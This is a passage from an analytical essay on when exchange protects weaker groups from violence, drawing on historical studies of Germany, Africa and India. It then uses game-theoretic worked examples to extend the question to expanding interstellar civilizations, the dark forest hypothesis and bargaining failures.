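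To better isolate cause and effect, Becker and Pascali also used a city's early specialization in trade to predict whether it had Jewish lenders. This raises the estimate of the extra shift from 13 points to 53. But the method is valid only if trade affected later violence solely by creating demand for Jewish lending. Trading cities also had Christian merchants who might have resented Jewish merchants, so the larger estimate is less reliable than the smaller one.

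There is little direct evidence of the competition. The study's sources record Jewish lending before 1519 but do not cover it systematically in the following centuries. The study shows that Jews had a smaller share of banking in Protestant than in Catholic parts of Prussia in 1882, more than 300 years later. It also describes competition between Protestant and Jewish lenders in Brandenburg, where the authorities later expelled the Jews.

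Exchange did not keep Jews safe before the Reformation either. Cities with Jewish lenders had more attacks than cities without them, partly because the cities with lenders were larger and partly because many of the others had no Jewish community yet. Rulers often taxed Jews in return for protection, which gave them a reason to allow some violence so that they could demand more tax. They also often expelled Jews and invited them back a few years later. This let them seize what they could without giving up the exchange for good, much like the robbers in the model whose victims have nowhere better to go.

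### African herders and farmers

In parts of Africa, herders and farmers use the same land but normally want it at different times of year. Farmers grow crops in the wet season, and herders bring their animals to graze on the fields in the dry season, after the harvest. Economists call this seasonal movement of herds transhumant pastoralism.

McGuirk and Nunn (2025), in *Transhumant Pastoralism, Climate Change, and Conflict in Africa*, describe the traditional relationship between herders and farmers as cooperative and study what happens when the rains fail. If too little grass grows in their own territory, herders have to move early and may reach the farmland before the harvest, when crops are still standing on the land their animals need.

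Some invented numbers show how much a few weeks can matter. Suppose a crop is worth 60 units to the farmer. After the harvest, the stubble is worth 20 to the herder and the dung is worth 10 to the farmer as fertilizer, so both gain from the visit. If the herd arrives a month early and eats the crop, the farmer loses 60. If the herd can't eat the crop, it may starve, and the herder would then lose 80. The early arrival has raised R, the shared resource, from nothing to a whole harvest, though neither side has become greedier. The herder could still pay the farmer 70 and leave both better off than if the herd starved, so early arrival creates a motive for violence without making it inevitable.

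To test this, the two economists combined ethnographic information on where herding and farming peoples traditionally lived with detailed data on rainfall and violent incidents from 1989 to 2018. They found that drought in the herders' territory leads to conflict in neighbouring areas. The violence is concentrated on farmland, occurs in the wet season, not the dry season, and depends on how much the lack of rain reduces plant growth.

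These details matter because they help distinguish early migration from other ways drought could cause violence. Early migration explains why a drought in one place should lead to fighting in another, and only in the months when crops are in the ground. If drought caused violence by making people poor and desperate, we would also expect fighting in the herders' own territory and in the dry season.

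McGuirk and Nunn attribute a "sizable proportion" of conflict in Africa to this process, particularly civil conflicts and attacks by religious extremists. Tufts Now's *Does Climate Change Lead to Conflict* (2025) reports that clashes have grown over about the last 20 years, especially in the Sahel (the dry belt south of the Sahara) and the Horn of Africa.

Drought has a weaker effect on conflict where foreign donors have paid for irrigation. Other kinds of aid do not weaken it, which suggests that water matters more than money. However, donors choose where to build irrigation and may prefer places that are already more peaceful.

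Human neighbours can avoid competing for a place by using it at different times, much as two of Gause's species did by feeding in different parts of a tube. This works only as long as conditions keep those times separate. Someone who watched herders and farmers only in years of good rain would wrongly conclude that they had no reason to fight.

### Religion, politics and institutions

Religious difference can't by itself explain these patterns, though all three cases involve groups with different faiths. In Africa the herders tend to be Muslim and the farmers Christian, and Tufts Now notes that their conflicts have taken on religious overtones. But the effect of drought on violence changes between the wet and dry seasons, while their religions stay the same. In India, Hindus and Muslims lived side by side in both the peaceful and the violent towns. Religious difference may still decide who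 joins a fight and how far it spreads.

Religious teaching is a stronger rival explanation in the German case, because the Reformation changed both teaching and lending at the same time. Martin Luther wrote a book urging rulers to burn synagogues, seize Jewish money and finally expel the Jews. Protestants who read it might have attacked Jews even without competing with them. Becker and Pascali test this by comparing cities under Lutheran and Calvinist rulers. Calvin was less openly hostile to Jews than Luther but more favourable to lending at interest. If preaching had been the main cause, the shift against Jews should have been greater in Lutheran areas, but it was greater in Calvinist ones. The comparison assumes that the ruler's denomination mattered more than the people's, although many people stayed Lutheran when their ruler became a Calvinist.

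The effects of exchange are hard to separate from those of politics. McGuirk and Nunn find that the effect of drought on conflict approaches zero as herding groups' share of political power grows. Using the same land is therefore not enough to produce violence. Herders with political power may be able to get safe grazing routes or compensation, while those without it may see force as their only option. Groups that share power may also have been on better terms to begin with, so political inclusion could be partly a result of peace.

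In India, too, the state could take the place of local arrangements. Jha found that ports differed most from other towns where Muslim rule had been shortest and Muslims had therefore had less government protection. With each century less of Muslim rule before 1707, a port's chance of a later riot fell by a further 8 percentage points. In independent India, the ports' advantage was also greatest just before elections, especially in states with little competition between parties, where politicians needed Muslim votes less.

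The Indian evidence also cannot separate the effects of exchange from those of the institutions that grew out of it. A town with active business associations, shared charities and trusted community leaders might stay peaceful even if Hindus and Muslims no longer needed each other's services. He argues that medieval exchange still has an effect through these institutions. If he is right, exchange may protect a weaker group mainly by giving both sides time to build institutions that outlast it.

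Research on other places is mixed, and it extends these studies rather than replicating them. Nico Voigtländer and Joachim Voth found less persistent anti-Semitism in German overseas ports that had belonged to the Hanseatic League, a medieval association of trading cities, which fits the Indian results. Irena Grosfeld and colleagues studied pogroms between 1800 and 1927 in the part of the Russian Empire where Jews had to live. Crop failures led to pogroms only when they coincided with political turmoil, and then in places where Jews dominated lending and the grain trade, so being useful did not protect them there. One explanation, from the crisis model, is that hungry debtors may care more about cancelling this year's debt than about borrowing next year.

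### From human groups to civilizations

None of these groups is a test of universalist ethics. The studies record violence, not what people valued for its own sake, and a selfish group would spare a useful neighbour just as a universalist one would. The two would behave differently in the first case of the worked example, where the stronger group could seize property worth 50. The property is worth about as much to its owners as to the robbers, so a universalist would see no gain in moving it from one to the other. It would also count the exchange on both sides, which is worth 60, and arrive at

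G = 50 − 50 − 60 = −60

where a selfish group arrives at 20. A real test would need groups that were known to hold universalist views, could profit from robbing a neighbour and had no reason to fear punishment.

An attack would not prove that the attackers were selfish either, since they might sincerely believe that a rival religion led people to damnation.

The conditions for protection may be harder to meet between worlds than between towns. A Muslim merchant who disliked his treatment in one port could sail to another, but a civilization can't easily move to another planet. A stronger neighbour could therefore demand tribute from it every year without losing the trade between them.

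Copying would probably be a bigger problem. Civilizations in different planetary systems would find it much easier to exchange information than goods, and whoever receives information can keep it after the sender has gone. Suppose a weaker civilization has scientific knowledge worth 30 units to a stronger one. If it sends everything at once, S falls from 30 to zero as soon as the message arrives. If it sends 1 unit a year, S is still 20 after ten years. Sending it gradually only helps if the stronger civilization can't make the discoveries itself in the meantime, and a much older civilization has probably made most of them already.

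A weaker civilization might have more to offer in things that only it can keep producing, such as new art, or in the chance to watch a living society develop. An attacker could copy its existing works but not those it had yet to make. The protection this gave would depend on whether the stronger civilization cared about such things.

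## Two civilizations expanding into the same galaxy

Two civilizations that use different resources can live side by side while each stays at home. Expansion makes this harder, because each keeps reaching places the other might want. The hydrogen-users and the water-users could fill the same galaxy without competing, one taking the gas giants around each star and the other the rocky planets. Whether they could keep avoiding competition depends on how much room there is, how fast they grow, and how many new materials they learn to use.

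### Reasons to expect lasting separation

In *MAD with Aliens?*, Janne Korhonen expects civilizations to have ample space for thousands of years at least. He treats the galaxy as a disk 100,000 light years across and 1,000 thick. Even a million civilizations spread evenly through it would be about 200 light years apart, and with roughly 10¹¹ stars in the Milky Way, each would have about 100,000 stars to itself. He makes an exception for a civilization that grows exponentially and strips each star system as it goes, but he doubts that our galaxy contains one, since nobody has seen the damage it would cause.

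Korhonen also expects very unequal civilizations to benefit from trade because of comparative advantage, but the gain may be tiny. Suppose an advanced civilization can make 100 probes or 100 star maps a year, and a backward one can make 1 probe or 2 maps. To make a map, the advanced civilization gives up a whole probe and the backward one gives up only half a probe, so both gain if they trade maps at three-quarters of a probe each. By getting both maps this way, the advanced civilization saves half a probe a year. If it could make another 100 probes a year from its neighbour's planets, a selfish civilization would not leave them alone for the sake of half a probe.

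Civilizations might also grow too slowly to meet. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (Haqq-Misra and Baum, 2009) offers this as an answer to the paradox, which is that we see no extraterrestrials although they have had ample time to settle the galaxy. In 1975 Michael Hart imagined colonists travelling to the 100 nearest stars, all within 20 light years, and their colonies then doing the same. If nobody paused between trips, the frontier would advance at a tenth of the speed of light and cross most of the galaxy in 650,000 years.

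Haqq-Misra and Baum reply that Hart took exponential growth for granted. On Earth such growth often ends, sometimes in collapse, because a finite planet can't supply ever more resources. Other human populations, such as the !Kung San of the Kalahari Desert, have not grown exponentially. Extraterrestrials who grew slowly might be able to travel between stars and still not have reached us, and those who grew fast may have collapsed. Haqq-Misra and Baum admit that the limit might be set by a planetary system's resources instead of a planet's, and that growth across a galaxy might be possible even if nobody has managed it.

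*The Grass of the Universe* (2024) welcomes their proposal because it questions a picture of extraterrestrials based on humans, the only intelligent species we know. The same caution applies to the !Kung San, who are also human. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) is more critical. It discusses C. R. McInnes's example of a civilization that lets its frontier colonies multiply but keeps the older, crowded ones within their limits. If that is feasible, a civilization could live sustainably at home while continuing to expand.

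In *Against the Empire*, Ćirković (2008) doubts that advanced civilizations would want to expand. He contrasts an "empire-state", which spreads from star to star, with a "city-state", which stays compact and makes the best use of what it has. He expects advanced civilizations to have left biology behind, perhaps as minds running on computers, and to have lost the evolved urge to leave many descendants. Spreading out would also slow their communication and make them less efficient.

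The need for energy would not force them outward either. Ćirković notes that fusion in stars converts less than 1 per cent of their mass into usable energy, while the gravity of a dead star could supply at least ten times as much. Taking sites from others would require a war, which would use up resources the civilization wanted for something else.

This shows that a civilization could stay compact, but not that all of them would. Ćirković himself says that minds that run on computers are easy to copy. A group that liked making copies could multiply faster than any animal. Even if only a few such groups left home, they and their descendants would settle the empty stars, whatever the majority preferred.

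In *Self-Preservation and Information*, Lane assumes that every intelligent agent wants resources, whatever its final goals, but he still expects little colonization. Carrying materials from another star would take more resources than producing them at home, so an advanced civilization would mainly want information from elsewhere. Two civilizations can study the same planet without leaving each other less to learn. But that comparison matters only if someone has to bring the materials home. Settlers can use them on the spot, and either a universalist or a selfish civilization could count the settlers' lives as a gain.

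### How separate resources become shared

Technology could give two civilizations with different needs a common need for matter and energy by making resources fungible, meaning that one can replace another. A hydrogen-user's food is useless to a water-user, but both could run machines on starlight. With enough energy, they could also make most chemicals from their elements and use nuclear reactions to turn light elements into heavier ones, as stars do.

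Suppose the hydrogen-users learn to use metals. Each unit of metal would give them 3 units of value, but processing it would use up 2.5, so they would gain only 0.5. That is still better than leaving the metal unused, so if they want as much value as possible, they would start taking any metals that nobody had claimed.

The hydrogen-users would not yet have a universalist reason to take the water-users' metals, from which the water-users make 2 units of value each. If the value lost in processing fell to 0.5, the hydrogen-users would gain 2.5 and would then have such a reason. A selfish civilization would want the metals as soon as it could gain anything from them. Competition for empty planets is therefore likely to start before competition for inhabited ones.

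The growth rate determines how soon this happens. A civilization that starts with one star and increases its use of resources by 1 per cent a year doubles its needs about every 70 years. After 1,000 years it needs about 21,000 stars. After about 2,500 years it needs all 10¹¹ stars in the Milky Way.

The speed of light makes this impossible. Nobody can travel more than 2,500 light years in 2,500 years, and a region of that radius in Korhonen's disk contains only about 0.25 per cent of the galaxy's stars, or about 250 million.

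A territory that expands at a constant speed cannot keep growing by the same percentage each year. The volume of a sphere rises with the cube of its radius, so a territory that has expanded steadily for *t* years grows by about 3/*t* a year. The growth rate is 1 per cent after 300 years and a tenth of 1 per cent after 3,000. It falls further once the territory is as thick as the galactic disk and can spread only sideways. McInnes called this limit on growth the light cage.

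A civilization that tried to keep growing by 1 per cent a year would therefore run short of resources long before it had settled the whole galaxy, because people in the crowded interior could not reach the empty stars fast enough. They would have to accept slower growth, get more value from each star, or take resources from someone else.

### When the frontiers meet

If two civilizations start 1,000 light years apart and each expands at a tenth of the speed of light, their frontiers meet after 5,000 years. The table shows how speed and timing change the result along the line between them.

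| Speeds | Head start for A | Years from A's start until they meet | Distance settled by A | Distance settled by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0.1 of light speed | None | 5,000 | 500 light years | 500 light years |
| A 0.1, B 0.05 | None | about 6,700 | about 667 | about 333 |
| Both 0.1 | 2,000 years | 6,000 | 600 | 400 |
| Both 0.1 | 10,000 years | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

In the last row, A reaches B's home just as B is ready to leave. Ten thousand years is very short next to the galaxy's age, so large head starts should be common. Haqq-Misra and Baum put the time a civilization would need to spread through the galaxy at 1 to 100 million years, and the age of the galaxy's thin disk at about 10 billion years. Suppose two civilizations begin expanding at random times in those 10 billion years. The chance that the second starts before the first finishes is about 1 in 5,000 if settlement takes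 a million years, and about 1 in 50 if it takes 100 million. Planets and life took time to develop, which would bring the starting dates closer together, but probably not close enough to make simultaneous expansion likely.

If expansion is possible, the first civilization to try it will usually have settled the galaxy before a second is ready to expand. The second would then develop inside the first one's territory, if the first had left it room to evolve.

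### Hanson's cosmic commons

Expansion can waste resources even if nobody fights over them. Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) models colonists who send ships, called seeds, to "oases" such as stars. Each new colony grows for a while and then launches its own seeds. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so whoever arrives first gets it.

Hanson also assumes that colonies want different things and are free to pursue them. Colonists who quickly turn a star's resources into more and faster seeds reach the next stars before those who stop to enjoy their star, and their descendants come to dominate the frontier. This can happen even if the first colonists did not want to race.

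The average number of new colonies each colony founds equals the number of seeds it can launch divided by the number it must launch for one to survive. If this ratio is above 1, some colonists can use the surplus to go faster and still replace themselves, so they take the lead. The race continues until the ratio at the leading edge falls to 1, when each colony there founds, on average, just one new colony with everything it launches.

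Colonists would also devote enormous resources to tougher seeds. Suppose only one ordinary seed in a trillion survives a voyage, mostly because of collisions with dust. If a tougher seed can penetrate twice as far, one in a million survives, because it faces the same risk as an ordinary seed on a voyage half as long. The tougher seed is a million times as likely to arrive, so it is worth a million times as much. A universalist would regret such a race whoever won, because the resources used on lost seeds could have supported valuable lives.

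Hanson's *The Great Filter* likewise predicts that other colonists will outnumber those who travel slowly, linger too long or choose not to multiply. In an online exchange, *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Wei Dai asked whether the pressure would apply only at the borders and leave the interiors relatively untouched. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for very long, but said that finding out would take a model.

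The race also needs many generations. *Space races* points out that settlement distances in Hanson's model are small, which gives selection many chances to act. A civilization that sent probes over very long distances would need few generations and could use limited resources. Restraint also loses a civilization little territory in a single meeting between two frontiers. If one of the civilizations in the table's first row slowed by 1 per cent to save resources, it would end up with 497.5 light years of territory instead of 500. The danger comes from its own colonies, which might compete with each other at every star along the way.

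In Hanson's (2008) *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate their behaviour during a crucial era. A universalist civilization that wanted to avoid the race would probably have to bind its colonists before they left, since it could not easily catch up with them afterwards.

### The grabby aliens model

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) apply similar ideas to the whole universe. They call a civilization "grabby" if it expands at a steady speed, visibly changes the space it controls, begins outside the territory of other grabby civilizations, and lasts unless another one displaces it. They assume expansion because species, cultures and organizations on Earth tend to expand, though they concede that this tendency does not always hold.

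The model has three parameters: how often grabby civilizations appear, how fast they expand, and how steeply their chance of appearing rises with time. The third comes from the idea that life must pass several very unlikely steps before it becomes advanced. With *n* such steps, the chance of passing them all rises as time to the power *n*. Hanson and colleagues use a middle estimate of six for *n*, so doubling the time multiplies the chance by 64.

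On that basis, humans seem to have arrived surprisingly early. About 95 per cent of stars last longer than the sun, some roughly two thousand times as long, so most advanced life should appear far in the future. Hanson and colleagues suggest that grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe and prevent this later life from appearing, so any civilization that finds the sky empty must have arrived before they filled it.

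Hanson and colleagues estimate the speed of expansion from the fact that we see no grabby civilizations. Suppose one started a billion light years away, ignoring the expansion of the universe. Its light would reach us after a billion years. At a tenth of the speed of light, its frontier would arrive after 10 billion years, so we would have 9 billion years to see it coming. At 0.8 of the speed of light, we would have only 250 million. Seeing none is therefore stronger evidence against slow frontiers than fast ones, and they conclude that grabby civilizations expand at more than half the speed of light.

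"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates that grabby civilizations, which expand rapidly and keep others from arising in the space they control, already hold 40 to 50 per cent of the universe. Each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, so two of them would hardly ever divide a single galaxy. Our descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. Quiet civilizations, which don't expand this way, would have to outnumber grabby ones by more than 10,000 to one for us to expect that even one other has ever existed in our galaxy. The model does not predict what happens when grabby civilizations meet, and allows for either war or peaceful borders.

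*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions whether we would see expanding civilizations. If machines can expand quietly, an empty sky is much weaker evidence that nobody is expanding. Hanson and colleagues had allowed that such civilizations might cause changes too subtle for us to have noticed, and they accept that we could then learn nothing about the speed of expansion from the sky. Their model also leaves it puzzling that we don't belong to a grabby civilization, since most people who ever live should belong to one if such civilizations fill most of the universe.

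### Why competitors may still prefer a bargain

Even two selfish civilizations that want the same stars have a reason not to fight, because war destroys some of what they could share. Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist explanations for war* that under very broad conditions there are settlements that both sides would prefer to a destructive and risky war.

Suppose two civilizations want a region worth 100 units. A has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war for it, B has a 40 per cent chance, and each side would lose 10 units by fighting. A can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from war, and B can expect 40 − 10 = 30. A should therefore accept any share above 50, and B should accept any share above 30. Both do better than they would by fighting if A gets between 50 and 70 and B gets the rest.

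In general, if A's chance of winning is *p* and the two sides' losses from fighting are *c*ₐ and *c*ᵦ, as fractions of the prize, the bargaining range runs from *p* − *c*ₐ to *p* + *c*ᵦ. Its width is the sum of those losses, so the more destructive the war would be, the more room there is for agreement.

The formula for G, the net gain from destruction, does not include this option. If A starts with none of the region and has no trade to lose, its G is 50. War is then better for A than getting nothing, but a peaceful share of 60 would be better still.

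A region containing thousands of stars is also easy to divide, and the line where the frontiers meet is an obvious border. So if the two civilizations go to war, shared resources only partly explain why. Something must also have prevented them from reaching or keeping an agreement.

### How bargaining fails

Private information is one obstacle to a bargain. Suppose A believes it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, while B believes A's chance is only 40 per cent. A will demand at least 70, and B will offer no more than 50. With these costs, no bargain is acceptable to both if A's estimate of its own chance is more than 20 percentage points above B's estimate of A's chance.

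They could settle the disagreement by comparing their forces, but each has a reason to mislead the other. A side may exaggerate its strength to demand a larger share, or hide it if it plans to fight. Fearon discusses the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, when many Russians had a low opinion of the Japanese army, possibly because it had deliberately concealed its strength.

A second obstacle is that one side may be unable to trust the other's promises. Suppose the region yields 10 of its 100 units in the first century and 90 in later centuries, and A's chance of winning a war rises from 60 to 90 per cent by the end of the first century. If B fights now, it can expect 30 units.

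If B waits, A could give B all 10 units from the first century. After that, A could expect 81 − 10 = 71 from a war over the remaining 90, so A would leave B at most 19. B can therefore get at most 10 + 19 = 29 from peace, which is less than it can expect from fighting now. Both would prefer a permanent division that gave B 35 and A 65 to a war, but B can't rely on A to respect it once A has grown stronger.

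Powell (2006) traces several kinds of war to large, rapid shifts in power that make promises unreliable. A bargain can itself cause such a shift when the disputed territory would strengthen whoever got it. Powell's examples include Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938 and the Golan Heights in the 1967 war. Settled star systems would often have the same effect, since each could build ships to back further demands. A civilization that gave up a few systems to keep the peace might be less able to defend the rest.

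The third obstacle is a prize that can't be divided, such as a planet that both civilizations consider sacred. Fearon thinks this could leave no bargain that both sides prefer to war, but Powell disagrees. The two could hold a lottery with the same odds as war, giving A a 60 per cent chance of the planet and B a 40 per cent chance, and avoid the losses of fighting. But the loser might refuse to hand the planet over, which is again a problem of trust.

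### What shared values would change

Two universalist civilizations with the same values would avoid most of these problems, because they would agree that the more efficient one should have the resource. They would have no reason to bluff about their strength, and the stronger one would have no reason to break its promises. If they were equally efficient, either could have the sacred planet. An honest disagreement about which was more efficient could still divide them.

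A selfish civilization could pretend to be universalist. A real universalist that leaves stars to this impostor loses little if the impostor uses them well, but a great deal if it produces little happiness or uses them to attack others. It is therefore more important for the universalist to know what its neighbour will do with the stars than why the neighbour wants them.

Universalists with different values can still fight, but they have less at stake if each also produces some of what the other values. Suppose each civilization considers a star the other holds half as valuable as one it holds itself. A civilization then gains half as much by taking a star, while its losses from war stay the same. In the earlier example, A would now accept any share above 40, and B would accept any share for A below 80, so the bargaining range doubles from 20 units to 40.

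If *w* is the value of a star in the other's hands compared with one's own, the range of divisions that both sides prefer to war has a width equal to the total value lost in a war divided by 1 − *w*. As *w* approaches 1, any division becomes better than fighting. Two universalists therefore have a reason to learn what the other values and produces before agreeing on a border. Trust remains a problem because, while *w* is below 1, the stronger side could still gain by breaking an agreement.

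### If another civilization settles the stars instead

The same reasoning applies to a civilization that has not yet expanded. If another civilization would settle the stars and produce something equally valuable there, a universalist civilization would lose little by staying home.

Suppose humans could produce 100 units of value by settling a region. If they don't, there is an 80 per cent chance that another civilization will settle it and produce 75 units. Without humans, the region would produce 60 units on average, so human settlement would add only 40. If the other civilization were certain to come and just as good at producing value, human settlement would add almost nothing.

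Delay would make little difference to this. Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilizations might take up to 2 billion years to arrive. A star that shines for a trillion years would use up only 0.2 per cent of its lifetime in that time, though many brighter stars would burn out.

Uncertainty about the other civilization matters more. If it is equally likely to produce 75 units of value or 50 units of suffering, the region's expected value without humans is only 0.8 × 12.5 = 10, and human settlement would add 90. Hanson's race for the cosmic commons gives some reason for pessimism, because the civilizations that expand fastest may be those that devote the fewest resources to anything valuable. But human colonists could end up in the same race.

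The argument applies only to empty stars and future lives. A universalist must still count the lives of people who already exist, so it would still be a harm if another civilization killed them. People who want human languages, art or families to continue also have no reason to be reassured by the argument, because another civilization would not replace those even if it were just as happy.

There is also a risk that humans and another civilization each stay at home because they expect the other to settle the stars. The 80 per cent chance in the example would then fall to zero, and the region would produce nothing. A universalist willing to let others go first therefore needs some evidence that they will do so.

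## The dark forest and attack without a shared resource

The hydrogen-users and the water-users have nothing to take from each other, but one of them might still attack out of fear. Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008) is set in a universe full of such attacks. Its civilizations are like armed hunters in a forest at night. A hunter who comes across another can't tell whether the stranger is dangerous, so he shoots first, and anyone who wants to stay alive keeps quiet. The idea has spread beyond fiction as a possible answer to the Fermi paradox.

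### Liu's argument

Liu's argument has four premises. First, survival is a civilization's primary need. Second, civilizations keep growing, while the total amount of matter in the universe stays the same. Third, no civilization can verify another's intentions. Even if two civilizations are peaceful, each may fear that the other distrusts it and will attack for that reason, which Liu calls a chain of suspicion. Fourth, technology can advance so fast that a primitive neighbour becomes dangerous before news of the change arrives.

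A civilization that discovers a weaker neighbour would then reason as follows. The neighbour may already be hostile, or may attack out of fear. It is too weak to be a threat now, but that may change, and as both civilizations grow they will eventually want the same matter. Asking about its intentions would reveal the asker's position, and the answer could not be trusted. Since survival matters most, the safest course is to destroy the neighbour now. Every other civilization can work this out too, so revealing one's position is suicidal.

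Ou (2026), in *Dark Forest Theory*, modelled the argument as a game and checked the proofs by computer. Two civilizations could accept the premises about survival and finite matter and still live in peace if they could verify each other's intentions, if someone enforced treaties between them, if attacks rarely succeeded, or if they could exchange messages often enough to reward good behaviour.

Only the premise about growth concerns resources. It is a forecast that civilizations with different needs today will compete as they expand, and it may be wrong. Ou's game has no term for resources, so its results about fear don't depend on this forecast.

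The survival premise is a stronger assumption than it looks. Lane expects every advanced civilization to protect itself, whatever its final goals, because it can't pursue them once it is gone. But if survival is only a means to those goals, a universalist civilization might accept its own end if another would carry on the same work.

### Fear without competition for matter

Without the growth premise, the civilizations in Liu's dark forest need some other reason to expect an attack. If they were all peaceful and knew it, the chain of suspicion would never start.

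In *MAD with Aliens?*, Korhonen suggests that the most dangerous civilization may be one that stays in its own planetary system. It doesn't compete with anyone for living space, but a single disaster could wipe it out, and any ship that can cross between stars in a reasonable time could cause one. A one-tonne probe at half the speed of light carries the energy of 3.3 gigatons of TNT, about half his figure for all the nuclear weapons on Earth. A neighbour might cause such a collision through malice, recklessness or a navigation error. The hydrogen-users and the water-users, with one planet each, would both have this worry.

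American planners reasoned in a similar way early in the Cold War. In 1954 a study group of the Joint Chiefs of Staff briefed President Eisenhower on a plan to start a war with the Soviet Union before it had enough thermonuclear weapons to threaten the United States. Supporters of preventive war argued that if war was possible it would happen sooner or later, and that a later war would be worse. The first claim holds only if the danger doesn't fade. A constant 1 per cent chance of war each year adds up to a 63 per cent chance over a century. If the chance starts at 1 per cent and shrinks by a twentieth every year, the total never exceeds about 18 per cent.

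Distance makes the fear worse because it hides how a neighbour is developing. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) describes an extreme case in which a civilization moves so fast that a year in the rest of the galaxy takes less than an hour on board. A neighbour could develop for 1,000 years while the travellers experienced about six weeks. The paper argues that this would give the travellers a strong motive to hide, or to send out probes to destroy possible enemies in advance.

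### The Hobbesian trap

Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018), in *A Game of Stars*, argue that contact between civilizations could lead to a Hobbesian trap, in which each side attacks because it fears the other will attack first. Their main reason is that the two sides may be unable to communicate. On an influential philosophical view, words get their meaning from how people use them, so someone learning an unknown language has to watch its speakers and interact with them. Civilizations that only exchange signals between stars have no shared setting in which to do this. They might exchange messages for centuries without understanding each other, and then they could not negotiate even if both preferred a bargain to war.

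A simple game shows how much fear it takes to start an attack. The payoffs are invented and only illustrate the reasoning. Each civilization values peace at 10 and being struck at −100. Striking first is worth −5, because it has a cost and ends the benefits of peace but removes the danger. If *p* is the chance that the other civilization will strike, then

value of waiting = 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 10 − 110*p*

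value of striking = −5

Striking is better when 10 − 110*p* is less than −5, or when *p* is above 15/110 (about 14 per cent). A civilization could therefore be 85 per cent sure that its neighbour was harmless and still do better to destroy it.

More generally, if peace is worth *P*, striking first costs *K* and being struck costs *L*, the threshold is

*p*\* = (*P* + *K*)/(*P* + *L*)

The table keeps *K* at 5 and varies the other two.

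| Situation | Value of peace | Value of being struck | Threshold for striking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual indifference | 0 | −100 | 5% |
| Some benefit from peace | 10 | −100 | about 14% |
| Symbiosis | 40 | −100 | about 32% |
| The attacker would carry on the same values | 10 | −20 | 50% |
| Symbiosis and the same values | 40 | −20 | 75% |

Symbiosis makes a civilization more willing to take risks for peace because it has more to lose by fighting. Indifference has the opposite effect. The hydrogen-users and the water-users have little to exchange, so even a slight fear could lead either of them to attack.

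The formula for G, the net gain from destruction, can include this motive. With *P* = 10, S is 10 and C is 5, and removing the danger adds 110*p* to G. A selfish civilization then has G = 110*p* − 15, which can be positive even though R is zero.

If neither civilization is hostile, waiting is stable when both do it, but so is striking, because each would then be right to expect an attack. Game theorists call a choice risk-dominant if it is the better reply to an opponent who is equally likely to wait or strike. Striking is risk-dominant here whenever the threshold is below 50 per cent. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis expect fear to push civilizations towards the risk-dominant choice, and they conclude that people underestimate contact as a threat to human survival. They would treat the location of an extraterrestrial civilization as dangerous information.

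### How far suspicion spreads

In Liu's novel, suspicion breeds more suspicion until attack is the only sensible policy. Ou shows that this escalation can stop. If 10 per cent of civilizations are hostile and all the others have a threshold of 14 per cent, the others have no reason to strike, and everyone can work that out.

Suspicion can spread if some civilizations are more nervous than others. Suppose a tenth of the peaceful ones would strike at a risk of only 8 per cent. Together with the hostile ones, they raise the share that strikes to 10 + 9 = 19 per cent. This is above the 14 per cent threshold, so everyone else strikes too. If only 3 per cent of the peaceful civilizations were that nervous, the share would rise to 12.7 per cent and stay there.

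Shared resources can therefore decide the outcome even in a game where civilizations attack out of fear. If 20 per cent of civilizations would be aggressive with competition for matter and only 8 per cent without it, a civilization with a threshold of 14 per cent would strike only if there was competition. Mutually indifferent civilizations, with a threshold of 5 per cent, would strike in both cases. Dropping the growth premise makes Liu's conclusion less likely but doesn't refute it.

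### Universalists in the trap

A universalist loses less from being struck if the attacker shares its values, because the attacker would go on producing most of what the victim cared about. In the table, the loss falls from 100 to 20 and the threshold rises to 50 per cent.

That figure still makes the universalist too aggressive, because subtracting only 5 for striking first leaves out what the victim would have produced. If the two civilizations are equally good, destroying the other is as bad as being destroyed, so striking is worth −20 − 5 = −25, while waiting is never worth less than −20. A consistent universalist that was sure its neighbour was just as good would therefore never strike first, however much it feared an attack.

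But an attack is evidence about the attacker's values. If half of all civilizations are universalist and half selfish, and 2 per cent of the universalists and 30 per cent of the selfish ones would strike, the overall risk is 16 per cent, but only one attacker in 16 would be a universalist. If being destroyed by a selfish civilization counts as a loss of the full 100, the average loss is 95, and the threshold falls back to 15/105, about 14 per cent. Counting the victim's value would raise the threshold again, but the hope of a like-minded successor raises it almost not at all, because like-minded civilizations are the least likely to attack.

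Kuusela and Roy (2024), in *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, tested the effect of such doubts in a computer simulation. Two civilizations observe each other imperfectly and choose between attacking, hiding and doing nothing. There are no resources to win. A civilization loses 1 unit if it is destroyed. If it attacks, it loses 0.1 if it is "weakly universalist" and nothing if it is selfish.

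In one scenario, a strong civilization thinks a weaker neighbour may soon overtake it. A selfish strong civilization always attacked. A weakly universalist one never did if it knew its neighbour was also weakly universalist and treated it as rational. When it thought the neighbour was equally likely to be selfish or weakly universalist, it attacked up to about 23 per cent of the time, mainly when it was nearly certain to be overtaken. The margin of error is almost 25 percentage points, so the size of this effect is very uncertain. The weaker civilization hid in roughly 30 to 50 per cent of cases under this uncertainty about values, but almost never when both sides knew each other's values.

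The simulation reveals less about selfishness than its labels suggest. A selfish civilization attacks so readily because attacking carries no penalty, and one with a penalty of 0.1 for using weapons would behave exactly like a weakly universalist one. Kuusela and Roy assume that an attack would use negligible material resources. They also assume that attacks arrive instantly and always destroy a weaker target, which removes most of the reasons for caution.

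### Deterrence between the stars

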